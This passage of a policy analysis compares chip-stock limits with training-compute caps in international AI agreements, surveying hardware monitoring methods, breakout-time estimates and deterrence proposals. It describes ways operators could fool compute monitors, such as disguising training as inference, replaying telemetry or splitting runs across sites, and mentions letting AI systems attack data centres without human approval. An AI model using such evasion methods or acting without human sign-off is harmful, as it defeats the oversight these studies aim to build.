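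| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 200,000 H100-equivalents | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 2 months |

Enforcing a lower cap on training runs requires inspectors to find smaller facilities. A verification system that reliably found every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would reasonably protect a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, as long as smaller sites could not combine their work. It would do almost nothing to protect the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that cap in under two weeks.

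The calculation depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the world stock. If the parties destroyed nine-tenths of the declared chips, the missing 200,000 H100-equivalents would rise from 1 per cent of the total to about 9 per cent. If the declared stock instead grew tenfold, their share would fall to about 0.1 per cent. In both cases, the missing chips would be just as useful for a secret run as before. An agreement that accepted a fixed percentage of error would therefore permit more hidden compute every year that the stock grew.

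Plan A is a US–Chinese agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group believes that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026). In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 300,000 would remain untraced, but the stock would be larger by the time the plan began. A passage quoted in the discussion under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The median estimate in the same discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which can fall within that range only if the world stock exceeds 100 million.

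The share of compute that is hidden does matter if the aim is to keep a secret project behind the legal ones. Plan A would allow monitored AI development to continue, and the group calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap legal projects at 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden project could then take the lead with fairly few chips, so the absolute number of hidden chips is the safer measure for that kind of agreement.

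### What inspectors do not need to know

Hidden chips undermine both kinds of limit, but inspectors need different evidence to prove a breach of each. If they discover 50,000 undeclared chips, that is enough to prove a breach of the chip limit, even if the chips have never been used. To prove a breach of a training cap, inspectors would also have to show that someone used the chips for a run above the threshold. That run may have ended months earlier, and the developer may have copied the finished model elsewhere.

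For declared chips, a limit on stocks is much easier to verify than a cap on training runs. Inspectors need to know which chips a party has and whether they are still in place, but they don't need access to its code, data or models. This would reduce the risk of inspections exposing commercial or military secrets, although foreign inspectors would still see inside important facilities.

A cap on training runs requires the same chip count as a limit on chips, and also a way to monitor what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart consider this monitoring difficult, and most of the verification methods they survey would need years of research and development before they could be used.

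## Verifying what chips are used for

The same chips can train models and serve them to users, so inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs need evidence that an operator's chips did the work the operator declared and nothing else.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods by readiness. The methods a treaty would need most, such as compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof of training, are among the least developed.

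| Method | What inspectors compare or restrict | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Partial re-computation | Training records against a repeat of selected steps | Needs research and development |
| Power and network measurements | Physical signals against known patterns of work | Deployable if operators cooperate; near-term if they try to evade |
| Meters inside chips | Operations performed against operations declared | Needs research and development |
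| Bandwidth limits | Data that can leave a group of chips | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Physical inspection | Equipment on site against the declaration | Deployable now |

"Near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "speculative" that nobody has a clear way to build it.

### Repeating part of the computation

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training records. As Ansari summarises it, firmware on each chip periodically saves the model's weights and sends a hash of them (a short digital fingerprint) to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors later choose some of the chips and examine their records. If the developer has logged which data it used, the inspectors can repeat the training between two saved points and check that they get the same weights. The developer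 cannot substitute different weights afterwards, because their fingerprint would not match.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If they checked 1 per cent of all segments at random, a forbidden run of 300 segments would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping every check, assuming that a check always exposes a false record. Shavit left developing a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work, and Ansari still describes such protocols as nascent.

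A successful repeat shows that the declared work took place, but the chips might have done something else in the remaining time. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to address this. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors verify the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. At half of their peak rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If 1 per cent of their time remained unexplained, they could have done 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of secret training. That is 30 times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but 3 per cent of the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

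### Measuring power from outside the chip

In training, chips process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. Inference lacks the last two steps, so it draws power in a different pattern. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. The weight update was the most recognisable part, probably because the chip is waiting for memory during that step and draws less power.

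The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule that flags the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

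A classifier of this kind may still miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded an H200 doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

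One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only half an hour, which is too little to establish the false-alarm rate for a busy data centre. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or investigate only the more persistent anomalies.

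The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the best-hidden run undetectable. The monitor raised no alarms on declared work either, so there was no sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training runs they arranged themselves. The experiment used one small model on one chip, whereas a commercial operator would have to declare and record many more kinds of work.

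A meter on a facility's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using a meter that takes two or more readings a second.

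The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring detected 87 per cent of these runs. In a small training test, the same disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. But all the facility power data were simulated. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power use, and some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of questions together, may have a similar rhythm.

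Recognising training does not reveal how much of it took place, which is what a cap limits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within a given power reading. An operation's energy cost depends on the numerical format and the data, and the operator controls both. Inspectors must allow for expensive operations, so an operator that runs its declared work cheaply can spend the difference on hidden work. The limit on hidden compute, as a share of the machine's capacity, is the smaller of two quantities:

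**energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b**

**time limit = γ × (1 − h)**

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and *r_high* and *r_low* are the most and least energy a declared operation can use. A hidden operation uses *r_hidden*, *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power, and *γ* is how many times faster the hidden operations run than the declared ones. On an Nvidia A100, declared 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, hidden 8-bit ones could use as little as 0.51, *b* was about 0.26 and *γ* was 2. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16, so an operator could hide 16% more operations than the machine could perform at full capacity in the declared format.

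That figure is pessimistic, because the hidden operations that draw the least power multiply zeros and would not train anything. But the researchers constructed one schedule that still hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the bound would fall to 5.9 per cent. Even 5.9 per cent of the 16-bit capacity of 100,000 H100s would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Power readings are therefore more useful for detecting training than for enforcing a low numerical cap.

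### Functions built into chips

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. They also designed ways to disguise training, using full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The improved version caught 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises that were not among the examples it had learned from.

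These results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the software could replay readings from an innocent job while the chip trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore propose protecting the counters against tampering, signing the readings cryptographically, and preventing the operator from replacing the monitoring software.

A meter that counted operations would come closer to measuring what a training cap restricts. Ansari describes three designs. Manufacturers could spread thousands of small security circuits across each chip, put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, or adapt the performance counters already in the H100. Adapting the counters would cost the least but offer the weakest protection, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Any meter would also have to assign operations to the correct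 run, since a run may use thousands of chips, each of which may work on many runs.

Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into enough chips would take another four. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about the separate processor. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed these designs among those without working prototypes.

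Governments have laboratories that could open and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers this impractical for thousands of chips. Ansari worries more about someone adding a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run. Since no chip can be completely tamper-proof, the proposed standard is that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find.

### Bandwidth limits and resident inspectors

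An agreement could also make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would not have to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Sending a model's text output takes little bandwidth, but training across groups normally requires them to exchange gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, which takes much more. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment but not the operator's code. In a stricter version, data could move between groups in only one direction, which would permit inference but stop gradients from travelling back. This would probably require custom networking equipment, and Scher and Thiergart do not know how easily an operator could get around it.

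Even completely isolating groups of chips from each other would enforce only a high cap, since a group of 128 H100s running at half of peak rate could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in three months. An agreement with a low cap would need much smaller groups or monitoring inside each one.

Resident inspectors could check that these links stayed slow, supervise reference recordings and respond to alarms. Their main task would be to protect the measuring equipment, because someone standing beside a server can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends security cameras to help protect the equipment. It also recommends checking building designs for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks designs at nuclear sites. Ansari notes that inspections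 take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would add staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which might reveal a run that the instruments missed.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to classify

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task through inference, which can take most of the compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. A developer can generate the attempts on one set of chips and update the weights on another. A power meter on the first set would then record only inference, even if the agreement counted that work as training.

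In one round of tests, Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference, or disguised continuous learning as inference. The classifier from the previous round detected only 48 to 57 per cent of these cases. After further training, it detected 87 to 100 per cent of the cases with disguises that were not among its examples. An ordinary reinforcement learning run can produce a similar mixture of training and inference without any attempt to hide it. The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson used fine-tuning and LoRA but not reinforcement learning, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

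Even if inspectors detected every weight update, they could still miss most of a training run's compute, which may go to generating text for training. To count that compute, they would have to know whether the generated text went to customers or into training, which requires much closer access to the operator's data than a power reading does.

### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs normally exchange gradients after every step, which requires very fast links. Developers can reduce this traffic by synchronising less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a language model whose training sites synchronised every 38 minutes. If a model has 10 billion weights of 16 bits each, a full exchange takes 20 gigabytes. Sending that every second would require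 160 gigabits per second, but sending it every 38 minutes would require an average of about 70 megabits per second, which a good home internet connection can provide.

By April 2026, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds, according to sources that Ansari cites. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than was used to train Grok 4. The copies of the model at different sites drift apart between exchanges of updates, so some of the work is less useful than it would be in one data centre. According to the same sources, it is unclear how far this kind of training can keep up with the largest conventional runs.

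But an evader may not need to keep up with them. Suppose 20 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each trained one model, and infrequent synchronisation wasted half their work. They would still complete 10²⁴ FLOP of useful work in about 28 hours, though 10²⁷ would take more than three years. A low cap is therefore much easier to evade through distributed training than a high one, even if the method remains inefficient.

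Distributed training weakens a limit on the number of chips in one facility, because a party can split its chips among several permitted sites with some loss of efficiency. It also weakens limits on bandwidth. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, report that large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips, and they doubt that bandwidth limits will remain useful for long. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by counting cooperating chips as one group, but inspectors could apply that rule only if they discovered that the sites were working together.

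A training cap has no such legal gap, since the same total applies whether the chips are in one building or fifty, but proving that the separate pieces belong to one run is difficult. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an openly available language model, could appear as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. A power meter at each site might detect the rhythm of training if the chips there worked in step, but it would not show that the sites were training the same model. Splitting a run would not affect a limit on a party's total stock of chips, because the number of chips is the same however the party arranges them.

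### The cost to confidentiality

Repeating part of a training run requires the model's weights, its training data and the developer's methods. Companies would be reluctant to show these to a foreign competitor, and governments would be even more reluctant to reveal military work. Power measurements can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, or text that users had entered. However, their classifier worked almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors may not need such detailed recordings. A facility meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal even less.

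Governments could reduce the exposure by repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak information. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since each side would have to trust the building, the chips and the software. They also describe secure processors that would compare a chip's memory with the declared work without revealing the contents. Nvidia's H100 has a protected computing mode that can prove some facts about the code it runs, but Ansari points out that this does not yet extend to work across many chips. Ansari also argues that better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict between privacy and verification.

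A state might insist on exempting its military data centres. An exempt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a low training cap in little more than a day, so such a cap would offer little protection unless inspectors had access to some of the state's most secret facilities. Under a stock limit, inspectors would only have to count the chips there, although the count would reveal something about the state's military capacity.

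### What each limit requires inspectors to know

| Information | Stock limit | Facility limit | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and speed of chips | Yes | Yes, at each site | Yes, to know how much work needs explaining |
| Links between chips and sites | No | Yes, if joint work counts | Yes |
| What the chips compute | No | Only to identify joint work | Yes |
| Which work contributed to which model | No | No | Yes |
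| How the party used its chips in the past | No | No | Yes, since the start of each run |

A training cap is also more vulnerable to interruptions in monitoring because verifying it requires past records. If inspectors lost access to a data centre for a month, they could still verify a stock limit by recounting the chips when they returned. But 100,000 H100s running at half of peak rate could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that month, and inspectors could establish what the work was for only if they had reliable records from their absence.

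## How quickly a state could break out of each limit

Detecting a violation is useful only if other governments can respond before the violator gets what it wants. Nuclear negotiators plan for this by estimating breakout time, usually the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear programme. American officials estimated at the time that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months. The deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having that much. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes copying this design for AI.

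Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the concentration in many small steps, so the time they take is roughly:

**enrichment time = work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)**

Engineers measure enrichment work in "separative work units". One bomb takes roughly 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,300 starting from fuel enriched to 3.67 per cent, because most of the effort goes into the early steps. Iran's older centrifuges each performed about 0.9 units a year. Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 of them and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and limited the low-enriched stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride,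 about a quarter of what a bomb would require.

| Centrifuges running | Starting from ample low-enriched uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 months | 7 months |
| 5,060 | 3 months | 13 months |

The permitted 300 kilograms would reduce the last figure to about 11 months. These rough calculations leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges, but they show why the negotiators wanted both limits. If Iran had kept its uranium, halving the number of centrifuges would have added less than two months to its breakout time. The extra time also depended on Iran staying within the limits, which it began to exceed in 2019, the year after the United States left the deal.

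### The same calculation for AI

For AI, breakout time has three parts:

**breakout time = time to obtain or reconnect chips + training time + time for post-training and deployment**

Suppose the forbidden capability takes one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the state's developers already know how to carry it out. At its 16-bit rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, so the run needs about 29 million chip-days. That is 289 days on 100,000 chips, or 29 days on a million. All 20 million H100-equivalents in the world could finish in under two days if they worked together, but they could not, because they belong to rival companies and countries and most of the links between their sites are far too slow. (With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, as assumed earlier for hidden clusters, all of these times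 would be 60 per cent shorter.)

The table adds two weeks to reconnect chips and a month for post-training and deployment. Both figures are assumptions for illustration.

| Limit in force when the state defects | Chips it can use | Training time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap only | 1 million | 29 days | 10 weeks |
| Ceiling of 100,000 chips, with a tenth of world production available | 100,000, plus 5,000 a day | 89 days | 4 months |
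| Ceiling of 100,000 chips, no new supply | 100,000 | 289 days | 11 months |
| Ceiling of 10,000 chips, no new supply | 10,000 | 8 years | 8 years |

Under a training cap alone, the million chips are already installed and powered, and are probably serving customers. The state only has to reassign them to a large training run. If the agreement had divided the chips into small groups joined by slow links, the state would also need new cables and switches, which could add weeks or months.

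A low limit on chip stocks forces a state to acquire more chips first or wait a very long time. No government would train one model for eight years, so in the last case the real breakout time is the time it takes to get more chips, which depends on who controls production. In late 2025, the world's factories made about 50,000 H100-equivalents a day. A state that could seize a tenth of this output and add the chips to a run already under way would finish in less than a third of the time it would need with its permitted stock alone.

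The state would also need somewhere to put the chips, and the second row of the table assumes that buildings and power are ready. xAI says it took 122 days to build its first Memphis data centre, which opened with 100,000 chips in a disused factory. A state that started with no suitable site might therefore take several months longer, though it could prepare sites in advance and describe them as ordinary data centres. A state without chip factories would be delayed for years if its foreign suppliers refused to sell.

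*AI Breakout Time* recommends a target of two to three years because estimates for AI are so uncertain that a nominal three years might turn out to be one, and a nominal one year might turn out to be four months. Under the assumptions above, making training take two years would require limiting each state to about 40,000 chips, with no new supply. OpenAI alone had access to about 40 times as many at the end of 2025.

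The least certain number in the calculation is the 10²⁷ FLOP assumed for a dangerous system. If such a system took 10²⁸ FLOP, every training time in the table that assumes no new supply would be ten times as long. A real project would also need experiments and might have to repeat failed runs, though the state may not have to start from nothing.

### Weights and methods as a head start

Low-enriched uranium mattered in the Iranian calculation because part of the enrichment work was already done, and a trained model's weights similarly contain the results of earlier training. If a state could get half the compute for a 10²⁷ FLOP run from an existing model, the run would take two weeks on a million chips instead of four. A limit on chips does not affect existing weights. A training cap makes it illegal for companies to train larger models, but lets them keep any models they trained before it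 took effect.

*AI Breakout Time* suggests destroying the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6, to move every party's starting point back. Inspectors could weigh the uranium Iran had left after it shipped its surplus abroad, but a state that deleted weights in front of inspectors could still have kept a copy. Deletion would also have a limited effect because anyone can download models with public weights, which the post puts only six to eight months behind the best private ones. The post treats weights and chips as partly interchangeable, so an agreement could allow a stronger model with a lower chip ceiling, or a weaker model with a higher one.

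Existing models also help researchers build new ones. A model that writes code and designs experiments may shorten every later stage of an AI project, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium does not speed up enriching the next, as the post points out. Progress toward a forbidden AI capability could therefore be fastest near the end.

Better training methods give a similar advantage. If a state had secretly found a way to cut the required compute by two-thirds, its 29-day run would take about 10 days. Even published methods can shorten a breakout if an agreement forbids their use, because a state that leaves the agreement can apply all of them at once. Restricting research would reduce this advantage, but that is a separate kind of limit from those on chips and training runs.

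### Open and covert violations

A state can break out openly, by expelling inspectors and using every chip it has, or covertly, with hidden chips or disguised work. For an agreement to deter either, the other parties must be able to act in time:

**time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time**

Governments can detect an open violation almost immediately, but if breakout takes 10 weeks, they have only those 10 weeks to agree on a response and make it work. That is too short for most economic sanctions to change a government's policy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on monitoring and intelligence to reveal covert projects. Against open defection, it relies on export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and ultimately on other states disrupting the project by whatever means they have.

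A formal withdrawal is supposed to leave more time. Article XV of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it withdraws. Inspectors probably could not certify this for a state that still had a million chips. The state would presumably have to give up most of them, and a government leaving because it wanted to build advanced AI would have little reason to agree.

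A covert project is slower because it has fewer chips, but the other parties may discover it late. With 200,000 hidden chips, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 145 days. If inspectors discovered it after 100 days, 45 days of training would remain. The state would then no longer need to hide the run and could move it to its declared data centres, where a million chips could finish it in about nine days. Under a training cap alone, a covert violation can therefore become an open one with most of the work already done. A low ceiling on chip stocks would prevent the state from having so many declared chips available to finish the run.

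Other parties could also respond to a violation by resuming their own AI development instead of stopping the violator. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long a leading country would have to do this if it paused and a rival secretly continued. In his model, the rival starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes.

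In the model, compute doubles every six months even while AI development is paused, so a rival that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. After two years of pause, catching up takes 5.74 months instead of 12. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the rival had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

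Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. They depend on assumed national interests and on a scenario in which AI can already automate the engineering work of building AI. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If an agreement caps training but lets chip stocks grow, its margin of safety shrinks every year even if everyone complies. In the model, freezing chip stocks would remove this cause of the decline.

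Faster detection can partly compensate for a fast breakout. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that agreements based only on verification become unstable if a brief, large-scale violation could give one side a decisive advantage. It adds that if verification works almost in real time, the violator would have to gain that advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Governments would still need time to decide how to respond after detecting a violation. Chips that enforced the rules themselves would avoid that delay, provided the state could not disable the mechanism.

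### Dismantling chips or monitoring them

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time may be too short if the chips still exist. If governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain that makes them, they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and that others could intervene much more easily. This estimate is rough and depends on closing the factories. If governments destroyed only the chips, factories working at the late-2025 rate could replace a million H100-equivalents in about three weeks.

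They still chose to let chips exist, because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI models and thought a less costly agreement would be politically easier. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the agreement, would be enough to stop a rogue state. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on enforcement, since a million chips at 40 per cent utilisation would reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes. Crossing the cap would not by itself produce superintelligence, but nobody knows how much more compute the state would need.

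Dismantling chips creates a security risk as well as an economic cost. If one party had hidden 200,000 chips and everyone else had destroyed theirs, the others could not respond by resuming their own projects and would have to find the hidden site and stop it. Dismantling therefore makes an open breakout take much longer, but it makes a successful covert one more dangerous.

The Iran deal took a middle course: Iran disconnected most of its surplus centrifuges and put them in monitored storage. Governments could do the same with chips, for example by storing them far from any suitable power supply. Inspectors would notice if anyone moved the chips, and the state would have to reinstall them before it could use them. But judging by how fast xAI built its Memphis site, this might delay a breakout by only a few months.

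### The threat to destroy a defector's data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a proposed agreement that the United States and China make in 2029 and that delays superintelligence until 2040. Plan A would let the stock of chips grow enormously. To keep breakout from becoming too easy, each country would be able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI, and under Plan A the two countries would deliberately make that sabotage easy.

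80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a plan in which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's sites would be within easy reach of the other's forces, so that the rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working, so either side could switch off its rival's chips by withholding the messages.

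Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why this threat matters so much. Plan A would hold back software progress while total compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The explosion could take longer than this, because some steps in AI research may take a fixed time however many chips are available. But even if it took ten times as long, governments would have only days to act in 2040.

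The other side would therefore have to detect a violation almost immediately and destroy the data centres before the defector could defend them or disable the shutdown mechanism. The defector might also copy its weights and methods elsewhere first, which would give it a head start when both sides rebuilt. Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres. A third major AI power would complicate the arrangement, because some of that power's sites would be within reach of only one rival, and the other would have to trust that rival to act.

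Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here it would discourage the injured party from responding, because destroying its rival's data centres would mean losing its own. In the Plan A scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much compute as the United States. But both countries also keep some chips in storage, where the threat can't reach them, and the American advantage in those is ten to one. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, China would end up relatively weaker than before. To prevent rapid rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

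Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval once they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone could intervene.

The arrangement also depends on the host countries. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Friedman adds that deliberate vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. One government might use its power over the other's data centres as leverage in a dispute unrelated to AI.

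Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite approach, banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities improve slowly through software. Breakout would then be slower because less compute would be available, and governments could still add hardware later if they found a reliable way to control it. Removing existing hardware would be much harder, since its owners would resist. However, better software can leak to covert projects, whereas large stocks of chips cannot. A reply in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives this as the reason for expanding compute while restricting algorithms. Forethought also concedes that more compute may be a safer route to capable AI than new algorithms, because developers could keep using models whose reasoning people can read.

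## How better algorithms weaken each limit

Breakout times can shrink even if nobody makes another chip, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same compute to train. But the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views.

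Researchers measure this improvement with *effective compute*:

**E(t) = A(t) × C**

A training cap limits the physical compute of a training run, C, but not A(t), the efficiency of training methods in year t relative to a base year when A equals 1. If methods improve threefold a year, A reaches 3⁵, or 243, after five years. A permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly half of the compute used to train Grok 4. If methods improve sixfold a year, A reaches 7,776 after five years, and the same run would achieve what takes about 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, or 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

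### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate, about 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly the model size and training data needed for a given error fell, using a formula that predicts error from those two quantities. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5× to 64×. The method assumes that every laboratory has equally good techniques at any time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

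Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assumed that:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's LLaMA families, because models in each family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k. Using k from the LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4× a year, using k from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×.

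Ho and colleagues also estimate that capability would keep rising by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed constant, compared with 0.55 units for leading models as compute grew. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart on this scale. Developers limited to constant compute would therefore take about three and a half years to make that much progress, instead of two.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was 60×. Overall, MIRI expected a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

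Few models lie on each line, so one unusual pair can have a large effect on the estimated rate of progress. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so benchmark scores exaggerate progress on other tasks.

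Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because newer models can learn from the outputs of larger ones. Under a low cap, developers might therefore approach the level of today's best models quickly through distillation, but going beyond them would probably be slower. The Epoch AI post gives a guess of around 10× a year for the overall rate of progress, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×.

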